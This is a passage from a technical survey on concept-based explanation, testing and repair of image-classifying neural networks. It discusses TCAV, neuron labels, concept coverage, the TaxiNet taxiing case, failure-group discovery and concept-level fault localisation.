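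For one neuron, the phrase "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98%, while "small round beards" had 26%. Labels from six earlier methods had average rates between 45% (Network Dissection) and 58% (CLIP-Dissect) on a ResNet-50, so roughly half of the pictures did not strongly activate the neuron. The labels are still informative, because a neuron unrelated to its label would presumably exceed the threshold for only a few per cent of the pictures.

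Ji and colleagues report 86% for their method, but they calculated this after discarding every label whose rate was below the initial average. Without that verification step, the method reached 73%, which is a fairer comparison with the others. Their test could also miss errors that CLIP and the image generator share, since both learned from captioned images.

Like the 80% criterion that Dalal and colleagues used, the activation rate ignores how the neuron responds to other images. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler found an extreme case, a neuron labelled "counter and bulletin board" that responded to 97.5% of images of its concept and 96.9% of other images. They repeated the earlier work by Dalal and colleagues with five sets of scene categories and tested labels on both kinds of image. They confirmed labels for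 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7 of the 64 neurons, with the lowest count in the set with the most categories.

After the network was retrained on the original categories, neuron 22's label changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus". Neurons in a dense layer have no fixed order, so there is no reason to expect a neuron to take on the same role after retraining.

### What a significant TCAV score can mean

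TCAV comes closer to testing use, because it measures whether a small step along a concept direction raises the score of a class. Comparison with directions learned from random images rules out the possibility that any direction would give a similar result, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested TCAV on synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes. One class was "striped triangles" of any colour. When all combinations of colour, texture and shape were equally common in training, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. They then trained another network on images where only triangles could be red, and "red" also received a high score. This network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so the researchers consider it unlikely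 that the network used colour. They attribute the score to entanglement, meaning that the direction for "red" also points partly towards "triangle".

The perfect test result shows that the network didn't need red to recognise triangles. Red could still have added slightly to the evidence for triangles that it would have recognised anyway, so the result is strong but not conclusive evidence that the network didn't use red. In a third version, red and triangle always occurred together, and their directions became almost identical. A test based on such directions can't determine which of the two concepts matters.

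In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) report a more striking failure. They trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs with the correct word, "cat" or "dog", written across each one, and tested it on all four combinations of animal and caption. A step along the direction for the caption "cat" raised the score for the class "dog" on every image, although no dog in the training data had that caption. Their own measure, which compares the outputs of a class classifier and a caption classifier, correctly linked the caption "cat" to the absence of "dog". But it changes no activations, so it relies on the mismatched images to separate the caption from the animal. The equivalent for wheels would be trucks with their wheels edited out and boats with wheels pasted on.

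The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues could identify striped images with over 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. A late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for tiger and leopard, while earlier layers suggested no effect. Over 16 concepts and six classes, they scored how well the layers agreed:

agreement = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the random baseline) − 1|

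The average was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less, and a score that low means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The researchers also prove that directions in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats with every step along the direction. This condition is very restrictive. They suspect that directions in different layers capture different aspects of a concept.

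Gradients add instability of their own. Mikriukov and colleagues found this more pronounced in early layers and advise smoothing the gradients there.

A concept direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. When Nicolson and colleagues learned a direction from images with stripes on the left, it mostly represented stripes on the left. Such directions can help test whether a class depends on a concept's location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ from the random baseline. But if wheels are always at the bottom of the example images, a truck on its side may get a low "wheels" score.

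Their medical example shows that meaningless scores can look reasonable. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and learned directions for signs that doctors look for. With random skin images as the contrast, the directions identified these signs with only 50–65% accuracy. The TCAV scores still looked sensible, with irregular features counting towards cancer. Using images without the sign as the contrast raised accuracy to 60–75%, but then opposites such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" had some of the most similar directions. The researchers concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful.

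The contrast images matter just as much for wheels. If they show frogs and deer, the direction may separate vehicles from animals. Images of trucks without visible wheels are a much better contrast, though they are harder to collect.

### Changing the concept inside the network

A better test of use is to change the concept in the activations and see how the output changes. In the 2025 workshop paper *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do this with individual neurons. They look for neurons whose activations differ clearly between images with and without a concept. To make the concept "present", they set each of these neurons to its median activation on images with the concept. To make it "absent", they use the neuron's median activation on images without it. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

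The main test used drawings of trains, for which a set of logical rules specifies the right answer. For example, a train with a passenger car and a reinforced car is type A. If a drawing shows only the passenger car, changing the network's neurons to make the concept "reinforced car" present should change its answer to type A. For four concepts, the output agreed with the rules in 91–100% of cases, including cases where the rules required the answer to stay the same. Each change involved only 11 to 21 of about two million neurons. Two concepts for traffic signs, "black symbol" and "black band", gave similar results.

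The same experiments show that how accurately a probe detects a concept is a poor guide to that concept's effects. Probes detected both "empty train" and "passenger car" with about 99% accuracy, and an empty train by definition has no passenger car. When the researchers made "empty train" present, the probe for "passenger car" switched to absent in 95.6% of the images, but "empty train" switched to absent in only 2% when they made "passenger car" present.

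To decide how many neurons to change, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite kept adding neurons as long as this made the output match the rules more often on validation images. This favours neurons that control the output. The results on separate test images show that changing a few neurons can make the network respond as if the concept were present, but they don't show that the network normally relies on those neurons.

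The correlation objection applies to these experiments too. In another experiment, the researchers covered the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, and a network's accuracy on the breed fell from 70% to 36%. When they changed the neurons selected for "ridgeback face" to indicate that the face was present, accuracy rose to 64%. But all the positive examples used to select those neurons were ridgebacks, so the neurons may represent the breed in general rather than its face. Neurons chosen by comparing trucks with frogs could likewise raise the truck score without representing wheels.

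A convincing experiment on wheels would therefore start from images of trucks with and without visible wheels. For trucks with wheels, the engineer would change the network's activations to set the wheel concept to "absent", then compare the drop in the truck score with the effect of equally large random changes. The scores for other concepts should stay about the same, or the change wasn't specific to wheels. A larger drop than the random changes produce would be good evidence that the network uses the concept. If the score doesn't drop, the network may still use it, because other neurons may carry the same information. Artificial activations can also form combinations that no real image produces, so it makes sense to repeat the test by editing the wheels out of the photographs.

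Removing a neuron is a simpler intervention. Ji and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly for members of the cat family. This is only one example, but it provides evidence both of what the neuron responds to and that the output depends on it.

### Completeness scores

Interventions test one concept at a time. The completeness score from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* measures whether a whole list of concepts contains enough information to reproduce the network's performance. The analyst reduces each image to its concept scores, trains a small network to rebuild the embedding from them, and passes the result to the original head:

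completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance)

Suppose a ten-class network is 90% accurate, but 74% accurate when its head receives only activations reconstructed from the concept scores. Chance accuracy is 10%, so completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.8.

The score can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose each of five concepts is present in half of the images, independently of the others, and the network answers "yes" if an odd number are present. All five together have a completeness of 1, but any four have a completeness of 0, because both answers are equally likely without knowing whether the fifth is present. The paper also divides the total completeness among the concepts according to how much each one adds, averaged over every possible order of adding them. Here, each concept gets a fifth.

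A low score shows that the list is missing something. A high score doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that for one yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no output h, the accuracy from the concept reduces to

½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c]| · P(c)

where h is +1 or −1 and the sum runs over "present" and "absent". The formula depends only on how often the concept and the output occur together. If the network recognises all the trucks in the earlier example correctly, "wheels" gives an accuracy of 96.5% and a completeness of 0.93. These figures would be the same for a network that ignores wheels entirely.

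### What evidence each use requires

One reply to the correlation objection is that it often doesn't matter whether a score detects the concept or something correlated with it. If an engineer wants to find photographs with wheels in a large collection, a score that only detects trucks will find most of them, and its precision and recall on a labelled sample measure how well it works. This reply holds as long as the collection resembles the sample. It fails if the engineer is looking for trucks with hidden wheels, which are often the more useful test images.

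Debugging and repair do depend on whether the network uses the concept. The toy network computes 2b and doesn't use w, even though w identifies wheels perfectly. So wheels hidden from view can't explain why it missed a truck, and strengthening w wouldn't fix the error.

| Engineering use | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling or retrieving common cases | Wheels are predictable | Precision and recall on a sample of the same data |
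| Finding unusual cases, or counting which cases the tests cover | The score tracks wheels | Checks within a class, and tests on images without the usual correlates |
| Explaining an error | The network uses wheels | Changes to the activations and the image, with matched controls |
| Repairing the network through the concept | The network uses wheels, and changing them leaves other behaviour intact | The same interventions, plus new tests for side effects |
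| Proving a requirement about the output | The condition tracks wheels | Checks within a class and on new images |
| Rejecting unsuitable inputs in operation | The score tracks wheels in the conditions of use | Tests under changed conditions, repeated after retraining |

A proof doesn't need a separate test of whether the head uses the concept. If a prover shows that every embedding in some region leads to the answer "truck", the proof already covers everything the head does with that region. But it can't show that the region corresponds to visible wheels, so its relevance to the original requirement depends on how reliable that correspondence is.

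## How do concepts help test a network?

Nobody can try every possible image, so a tester needs a way to decide when to stop. For conventional software, the usual guide is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so researchers looked for something inside the network to measure in place of branches.

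### Counting neurons

DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, counted neurons. A neuron is covered if at least one test input raises its activation above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

The two-neuron example from which Prophecy learned its patterns shows the weakness of this measure. The input (1, 0) turns on both A and B, so a single test gives 100% coverage. The input (4, 3) also turns on both, but the network gives it a different answer, and a tester who stopped at full coverage would never try it. A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but there is still no reason to expect the remaining faults to involve the uncovered neurons.

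Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing programs that alter images to fool a network and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and wrong answers concentrated on fewer classes. Yan and colleagues reported the same year that tests generated to raise coverage uncovered fewer defects than ordinary gradient-based attacks, and a 2022 replication confirmed this. These studies mostly concern failures caused by artificial changes to images, so they are weaker evidence about natural failures, such as those caused by shadows. Still, they give testers little reason to treat high coverage as a sign of thorough testing.

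### Counting concepts

Concept coverage counts properties of the input instead of neurons. The tester lists the concepts and their values, then measures what share of the values appears in the test set. The same can be done for combinations of values. Here is how 100 runway images might divide between two concepts (the numbers are invented):

| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skid marks | 0 | 12 |
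| Light skid marks | 18 | 40 |
| No skid marks | 5 | 25 |

All five values appear, so single-value coverage is 100%. Pair coverage is five out of six because no image shows a shadow together with dark skid marks. If the tester requires at least ten images for each pair, pair coverage drops to four out of six.

Combinations of concepts matter because a network may handle two conditions separately but fail when they occur together. Gannamaneni, in *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, warns that poor performance on images with one property may come from an interaction of several, such as location, contrast and occlusion. But the number of combinations grows quickly as concepts are added. Ten concepts with three values each allow 59,049 complete combinations, but only 405 pairs of values. A single image covers 45 of those pairs, so covering every pair is often a realistic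 target.

An engineer can tell from an uncovered pair what kind of image to look for, but not from an uncovered neuron. But concept coverage depends on which concepts are listed, so a test set without birds on the runway can score 100% if nobody thought to list them. The case for concept coverage also rests more on its usefulness to engineers than on evidence about faults, since the TaxiNet study didn't test whether higher coverage reveals more of them.

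### What the TaxiNet tests covered

The TaxiNet team found large gaps in its 450 test images while annotating them for the ten concepts. Every image showed cloudy daylight and high visibility, and none showed an object on the runway other than runway lights. The team could therefore tell the domain experts which images to add before extracting any rules.

This part of the analysis used only human labels. Rules extracted from the network's activations couldn't have revealed the missing weather conditions, because all the images showed the same weather.

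The rules can label images that nobody has annotated. The team applied its two centre-line rules to all 2,000 test images. The "present" rule matched 1,822 images and the "absent" rule matched 79, which leaves 99 undecided if no image matched both. The team checked some of the images to estimate the labels' accuracy.

The validation results that Formica and colleagues reprint give the "present" rule a precision of 93%, which suggests that about 128 of the 1,822 images labelled "present" have no centre-line. That is more than the 79 images labelled "absent". The rule's precision and recall also imply that about 85% of all the images show a centre-line. If so, about 300 of the 2,000 don't, and the "absent" rule found only a quarter of them.

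This doesn't match the 12% recall measured for the "absent" rule in validation. At that recall, 79 correct matches would imply about 660 images without a centre-line, more than twice as many. The discrepancy is unsurprising because the 12% came from very few images, but it shows how uncertain these figures are.

Using the labels, the team calculated the network's average error separately for images with and without each concept, and how often the output violated the requirement of at most 1 metre and 5 degrees. The network was inaccurate on images labelled "shadow present" or "dark skid marks", and its output violated the requirement on a high percentage of them. It also performed poorly on images without a centre-line, as one would expect, since both outputs are measured from that line.

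### How labelling errors distort the rates

These comparisons are only as good as the labels. Let v₁ be the violation rate among images with a concept, v₀ the rate among images without it, and p the precision of the rule for "present". If the images that match the rule are typical of their kind, the measured rate is

m₁ = p · v₁ + (1 − p) · v₀

Suppose a network violates its requirement on 10% of images with a centre-line and on 60% of images without one. If the centre-line labels have a precision of 93%, then 7% of the images labelled as having a centre-line lack one. The tester therefore measures a violation rate of 0.93 × 10% + 0.07 × 60%, or 13.5%, which is about a third higher than the true rate of 10%.

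The tester can correct for this with the rule for "absent". If that rule has precision q and the violation rate among its matches is m₀, then

v₁ = (q · m₁ − (1 − p) · m₀) / (p + q − 1)

In the example, with q = 1 and m₀ = 60%, the formula gives (13.5% − 4.2%) / 0.93, which is the true 10%. The formula works less well for imprecise rules. The two rules for "vehicle parked" in the street scenes have precisions of 71% and 70%, so the formula divides by only 0.41, which magnifies any random error in the measured rates.

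Low recall can bias a test's results, because the network may behave differently on the images a rule misses. The rule for "shadow present" had no false positives in validation but found only 69.2% of the shadows. Suppose 1,000 images show a shadow, and the network violates its requirement on 40% of the 692 that the rule finds but on only 10% of the 308 it misses, perhaps because those shadows are faint. The tester measures 40%, while the true rate is (277 + 31) / 1,000, or about 31%. To correct this error, the tester needs a random sample of images labelled by hand, because precision and recall don't measure how the network behaves on the missed images.

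There is good reason to expect such differences, because the rule uses the activations of the network being tested. If a worn centre-line hardly affects those activations, the rule may fail to detect it on the same images where the position estimate is wrong. Labels from people, or from a different model, are less likely to be wrong on the same images as the network.

Low recall can also make a test set's coverage look worse than it is. The rule for dark skid marks had a recall of 43.5%. If this rule and the shadow rule miss images independently, together they find only 0.692 × 0.435, or 30%, of the images that show both a shadow and dark skid marks. An empty cell in a coverage table may mean that the rules missed the images, so it makes sense to search for them by hand before paying for new ones.

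### Varying the scene in a simulator

A high violation rate for images with shadows doesn't show that shadows cause the errors, since those images may differ from the rest in other ways. In a simulator, a tester can change the shadow and keep everything else the same.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes such a search on a version of TaxiNet supplied by Boeing. The researchers described each scene by six parameters, and a tool called VerifAI chose the values to try. For each set of values, a flight simulator rendered the runway and TaxiNet steered the aircraft for 30 seconds. The main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre-line.

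The VerifAI researchers report that the system couldn't properly handle runway intersections. It could also make errors when the aircraft's own shadow was visible, which happened only at certain times of day and in certain weather. The later analysis of activations likewise found a high violation rate for shadows.

The results for skid marks don't agree. The simulator team initially varied a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. The two teams may have tested different versions of the network, and a drawn tyre mark may not closely resemble real ones. Images with dark skid marks may also be difficult for another reason, such as the part of the runway where the marks occur. An engineer who collected more images of skid marks based on the violation rate alone could be addressing the wrong problem.

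Newer work uses groups of test images to predict how a whole system behaves over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides Boeing's TaxiNet images into a bright set and a dark set. The researchers build a separate probabilistic model of the network's mistakes from each set and use it to analyse 20 time steps of taxiing in that lighting. They compare this approach with using a single model built from all the images.

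An invented example shows why the division matters. Suppose the network errs on 2% of bright images and 20% of dark ones, and half of the runs take place in each light. The pooled error rate is 11%, so if errors in different steps were independent, the chance of 20 steps without an error would be 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. The true chance is 67% in bright light and 1% in the dark, or 34% on average, so the pooled estimate is too low for bright runs and far too high for dark ones.

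The simulator search and the division by brightness both use descriptions of the inputs and the resulting behavior of the network or the aircraft, without using the network's activations. The input descriptions therefore remain valid after retraining, while concept rules have to be extracted again.

### Finding groups of failures that nobody listed

The methods so far start from a list of concepts. Others start from the images on which the network failed and look for what those images have in common. SAFE, the method in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, passes these images through a separate model trained on ImageNet and clusters them by that model's features. HUDD, an earlier method from the same group, uses the network's internals, clustering the failures by heatmaps of neuron relevance. With both methods, someone still has to look at each cluster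 and work out what its images share.

Domino (2022) uses CLIP to name the groups automatically. It looks for groups of images that are close together in CLIP's latent space and have similar true labels and network predictions. It then compares each group with a large collection of phrases and picks the ones whose text embeddings fit best. For example, if a classifier often misses trucks in snow, those images may form one group, and a phrase about snow may fit it best.

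The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 known groups of failures. It identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the group in 35% of settings. Domino can only find failures that appear in the data it receives, so if the test set contains no snow, it can't discover that snow is a problem.

AdaVision (2023) gets around this by using a human tester and a much larger collection of images. The tester describes a group in words, and the program uses CLIP to retrieve matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. For a few of these, the tester marks whether the network handled each one correctly. The next search favours images similar to the failures, and the process repeats until the group is well explored. A language model, GPT-3, then suggests further groups. In user studies, the groups found this way had failure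 rates two to three times as high as groups found by automatic clustering.

Part of this advantage exists because AdaVision steers its search towards failures and can draw on far more images. The failure rate within a group also doesn't show how often that group will occur in use. A network that fails on 60% of very rare scenes may be safer than one that fails on 5% of ordinary ones.

Both methods need only the tested network's outputs, and CLIP supplies the descriptions. They can therefore find failures involving something the network doesn't represent at all, which a rule read from its activations can't do. But they depend on what CLIP can distinguish. "Snow" is probably easy for CLIP, but "the aircraft is slightly left of the centre-line" is likely to be hard.

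### Selecting tests from activations

Activations can also help a tester choose which unlabelled images to check first. Gopinath and colleagues (2025) list test coverage among the uses of Prophecy's rules. Each rule describes a group of inputs with similar activations at one layer and the same outcome, so a tester could count how many of these groups the test set includes. This is more informative than counting individual neurons, because a rule describes a combination of activations that leads to an outcome.

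One example rule uses seven bounds on activations in a dense layer to predict when a digit classifier will make a mistake. Of the held-out images that matched the rule, 80% were misclassified, and these made up 30% of all misclassifications. A tester who labels the matching images first should therefore find errors much faster than by picking images at random, since classifiers of this kind get nearly all digits right. The evidence is limited, though, because these percentages are consistent with as few as 12 errors among 15 matching images. The rule also isn't linked to a concept, so it identifies images likely to be misclassified without explaining what they have in common.

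### Searching for violations of a concept rule

A more ambitious approach is to generate inputs that make the network contradict itself. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, build on adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a wrong answer. An ordinary attack on a traffic-sign classifier tries to turn "stop sign" into something else. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose to attack a rule instead, for example

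red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign

An image violates the rule "a red octagon is a stop sign" if the network detects red and an octagon but doesn't classify the image as a stop sign. The classifier has no outputs for "red" or "octagonal", so the tester attaches a linear probe for each concept to a hidden layer. The probes can use different layers, which helps if simple visual concepts are easier to read in earlier ones. Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer labelled examples to CLIP's vocabulary here because related words such as "circle" and "octagon" may be hard to separate in CLIP.

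An attack needs a number that it can increase step by step, whereas a logical rule is simply true or false. Fuzzy logic solves this by allowing truth values between 0 and 1. In one common version, "and" becomes multiplication and "not a" becomes 1 − a, so the degree of violation is

violation = red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

Suppose an ordinary stop sign scores 0.95 for "red", 0.90 for "octagonal" and 0.98 for "stop sign". The violation is 0.95 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.98), or about 0.02. If a small change to the image shifts the scores to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, the violation rises to 0.58. But if the change lowers "red" to 0.05 and "stop sign" to 0.10 while "octagonal" stays at 0.90, the violation is only 0.04. That last image would count as a success in an ordinary attack, although the network's answer is consistent with the concepts it detected. Because the formula is differentiable, a tester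 can run existing gradient-based attacks on it almost unchanged.

The approach can also reveal a problem when the network's final answer is right. For the rule "not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign", the search may find an image that the network still correctly classifies as a stop sign even though the probe no longer detects an octagon. An attack that looks only for wrong answers would miss this image.

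*Attack logics, not outputs* is a position paper whose evidence consists of short proofs. Dankworth and Schwalbe show that ordinary attacks are a special case of theirs in which the condition contains no concepts. They also prove that adding concepts to the condition can't enlarge the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. This follows because an image that violates "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign" must meet every requirement of an ordinary attack and also keep both concepts present.

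They hope that the smaller set will make the search more efficient, but the proof doesn't establish this. Every successful attack on the rule is also a successful ordinary attack, so the smallest change that breaks the rule is at least as large as the smallest change that flips the answer, and it may well be harder to find. Their other main hypothesis is that images found this way are especially useful for retraining. They outline experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs to test these claims, but report no results.

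A more basic problem is that the search may fool the probe rather than the network. If the attack makes the sign look grey and the probe still outputs "red", the rule counts as violated even though "not a stop sign" may be a reasonable answer. Dankworth and Schwalbe acknowledge this and expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic that connects them, because the probes are imperfect. A tester would therefore have to look at each image to decide whether the probe or the network is at fault. Even then, a contradiction reveals a flaw in the network's reasoning only if the network uses the concept. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist, because only a proof can rule that out.

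Retraining the network on the images found in testing can make the attached probes inaccurate, because it changes the network's weights. Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest freezing the layers up to the probes, or retraining the probes along with the network.

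## How do concepts help locate and repair faults?

Testing gives the engineer a set of inputs that the network gets wrong. Before deciding what to change, the engineer can look for the part of the network where the answer goes wrong and for the concepts involved. This is similar to stepping through a program to find the faulty line, except that a trained network has no such line.

### Encoder or head?

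Hu and colleagues use CLIP as a referee to decide whether the encoder or the head is at fault. For each image that the network misclassifies, they take these steps:

1. CLIP classifies the image directly, by picking the class whose caption fits best. If CLIP is wrong too, the image drops out.
2. The network's encoder produces an embedding, and the alignment map carries it into CLIP's latent space.
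3. CLIP classifies the mapped embedding.
4. If this answer differs from CLIP's own answer in step 1, the image counts as an encoder error. If the two agree, it counts as a head error.

Hu and colleagues reason that if CLIP can still recover "ship" from the network's embedding, the encoder worked and the head caused the error. For one photograph of a ship, CLIP predicted "ship" both times while ResNet18 predicted "dog", so this is a head error. When an image has both faults, they count it as an encoder error, because a new encoder would need a new head anyway.

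ResNet18 misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and the procedure labelled 61 of them encoder errors (42%) and 84 head errors (58%).

The procedure assumes that CLIP is right and that the map is good. CLIP was right on 98.79% of the test images, but on only 14.8% after changes to properties such as brightness, so this version of CLIP can't help with failures caused by lighting. The quality of the map is harder to judge. If the map loses the information that distinguishes ships from frogs, a good embedding will look like an encoder error.

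A "head error" is also weaker evidence of a fault in the head than the name suggests. Apart from a factor shared by all classes, CLIP's score for a class is a weighted sum of ResNet18's 512 activations plus a constant. ResNet18's own head computes the same kind of sum with different weights. So a head error means that a second linear classifier gets the image right, and two imperfect classifiers will nearly always disagree on some images.

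To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network on purpose by randomising the weights of a few neurons.

| Damage | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Final classification layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3, usual cut (block in the encoder) | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual block 3, earlier cut (block in the head) | 438 | 3,809 |

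The method traced 91% of the errors to the encoder when the encoder was damaged, and 98% to the head when the head was damaged. The damage was extreme, so subtle faults may be harder to locate. CLIP classifies about 4,940 of the test images correctly, and each damaged network got roughly 95% of those wrong, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

In the row for the damaged head, the encoder is the same as in the healthy network, so the mapped embeddings are the same too. Since the number of encoder errors still rises from 61 to 101, CLIP must misclassify the embeddings of at least 40 images that the healthy ResNet18 classified correctly. That is about 1% of the correctly classified images, compared with 42% of the misclassified ones, so a disagreement in step 4 does indicate a problem. However, swapping ResNet18's head for the second classifier would fix 84 errors and introduce at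 least 40 new ones.

The attempt to locate damage in a single residual block failed. With the usual cut, the damaged block was in the encoder, but 72% of the errors were attributed to the head. An engineer who saw only this result would have tried to repair a healthy head. Moving the cut in front of the block made the block part of the head, and the share of errors attributed to the encoder fell from 28% to 10%, as it should. One possible reason for the failure is that the map was learned from healthy activations and ignores directions that hardly vary in them. If the head responds to those directions, damage along them can cause errors while barely moving the mapped embedding.

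### Which concepts went wrong?

Hu and colleagues describe faults in words using semantic heatmaps, which are tables with the 18 concepts as both rows and columns. The cell in row "wheels" and column "tail" gives the share of images in a group for which the strength predicate "wheels > tail" holds. A differential heatmap shows the absolute difference between two heatmaps. If "wheels > tail" holds for 90% of correctly classified trucks and 50% of misclassified ones, that cell of the differential heatmap is 0.40.

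The test set has 502 trucks, of which ResNet18 misclassified 28. CLIP classified 22 of those correctly, and the procedure split them into eight encoder errors and 14 head errors. Hu and colleagues compared the heatmap for each group with the one for the 474 correctly classified trucks. The average difference over all 324 cells was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. They took this as confirmation of the split, since a heatmap describes the encoder's output and should look nearly normal when only the head is wrong.

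With so few images, however, chance alone produces differences of this size. If a predicate holds for 80% of trucks, a random sample of eight trucks would deviate from that proportion by about 0.12 on average, and a sample of 14 by about 0.09. The gap between the two groups may therefore come mostly from their different sizes.

The individual cells are more informative. Among the 72 predicates that matter for trucks, the head errors had only two differences above 0.2, for "wheels > wings" and "text > tail". The encoder errors had ten differences between 0.25 and 0.45. Four of these were for predicates with "wheels" on the left and four for predicates with "text" on the left, so Hu and colleagues conclude that the network seems to be faulty on images with wheels or text.

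That conclusion is only a reasonable lead for an engineer. A difference of 0.25 amounts to two of the eight images in the group. "Text" also scored poorly on trucks that the network classified correctly, so its low score isn't specific to the errors. If the encoder mistakes a truck for a plane, "wings" will naturally score higher than "wheels", and the heatmap may then just restate the wrong answer without showing its cause.

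Hu and colleagues also applied the procedure to adversarial images made with projected gradient descent. This method changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, while keeping every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original (here 8 on a scale of 255). ResNet18 misclassified all of these images, and 93.27% of the errors were encoder errors. This is plausible, because the attack can affect the head only by moving the embedding. The high percentage also means that the embeddings usually moved far enough to fool a second classifier that the attack didn't target.

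In the heatmaps for attacked trucks, "rectangular > horns" and "long > ears" changed by at most 0.05, while "wheels > tail" and "metallic > long-snout" changed more, as did most of the predicates relevant to trucks. Under a second attack, which limited the total change across the image to the same small number, ResNet18 kept an accuracy of 96.3%. That limit is far stricter, so the result is little evidence of robustness in general.

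### What would have corrected the mistake?

A differential heatmap needs a group of failures. An older method works on a single one, by asking which concepts the engineer would have to add to the embedding, or remove from it, to get the right answer. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, learned a direction for each of 170 concepts from about 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. They kept the 168 directions that worked on held-out images. For a misclassified image with embedding z and true class y, they then search for amounts w₁, w₂, … that minimise

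loss(y, head(z + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

where c₁, c₂, … are the concept directions, scaled so that an amount of 1 is the most of that concept in any training example. The first term is small when the head gives the right answer. The other two penalise large amounts, so that the explanation involves few concepts. If the network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, the result might be a positive amount of "stripes" and a negative amount of "polka dots".

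The search also limits the amount of each concept, so it can't add a concept that the image already shows or remove one that is absent. Without these limits, the method sometimes attributed a mistake on an image of a dog in water to a lack of water.

Abid and colleagues tested the method on faults they had planted. In each of 20 scenarios, they trained a network on five kinds of animal, with one kind always appearing alongside the same cue, such as dogs in snow. In that example, they then checked whether "snow" was among the three highest-scoring concepts for misclassified images of dogs without snow. On average, the planted cue was in the top three for 95% of the images, compared with 4% for a network trained without the planted cue, so the result can't come from the test images or the list of concepts alone. TCAV's sensitivity for single images, which considers only a tiny step along one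 direction, found almost none of the cues.

Two medical cases are closer to practice. A skin classifier was trained to recognize allergic contact dermatitis on 259 images of the lightest skin and only 24 of dark skin. In 23 of the 24 dark-skinned test cases that it got wrong, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. A chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal views failed on images taken from the side, and "lateral view" had the most negative score in all 150 failures examined. In both cases, the researchers had listed the relevant concept beforehand. When they left a planted cue off the list, the method identified concepts that resemble it or often occur with it, which could still help an engineer find the fault.

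### Repairs and their measured effects

When a concept looks suspicious, the most direct repair is to add training data that contains it. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) did this for a network that marks lost cargo on roads, pixel by pixel. While browsing image patches with poor accuracy, a user noticed that the network sometimes missed cargo in the shadow of a tree. To check whether this was a coincidence, the user marked a few patches with and without shadows, and a small network learned to find more of them from the cargo network's activations. The cargo network did perform worse on images with shadows.

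The researchers then drew artificial shadows across cargo in the training images and trained the network further. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between the marked region and the true one.

| Network | Cargo before | Cargo after | Road before | Road after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN | 50.6% | 53.1% | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 57.4% | 58.6% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

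The gains on cargo are modest but larger than the variation between runs (0.5 and 0.3 points). The user had found a problem with cargo, but the largest gain is on the road, so part of the improvement may come from extra training or more varied images in general. Separate scores for cargo inside and outside shadows would show whether the repair fixed the original fault.

Another kind of repair leaves the encoder alone and changes how the head uses a concept. With a linear head, an engineer can remove a concept's influence on a class by arithmetic. If w is the list of weights for the class and v is the concept direction, with length 1, the new weights are

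w′ = w − (w · v) v

A step along v then no longer changes the score. Suppose the weights for "truck" are (2, 1) and the direction for "asphalt" is (0.8, 0.6). Then w · v is 2.2, and the new weights are (0.24, −0.32). But if the direction for "wheels" is (1, 0), it overlaps with the direction for asphalt, and the influence of wheels falls from 2 to 0.24. An engineer who meant to remove only the influence of the road would also remove most of the influence of the wheels. Last-layer retraining does not need concept directions, but it requires images in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the answer.

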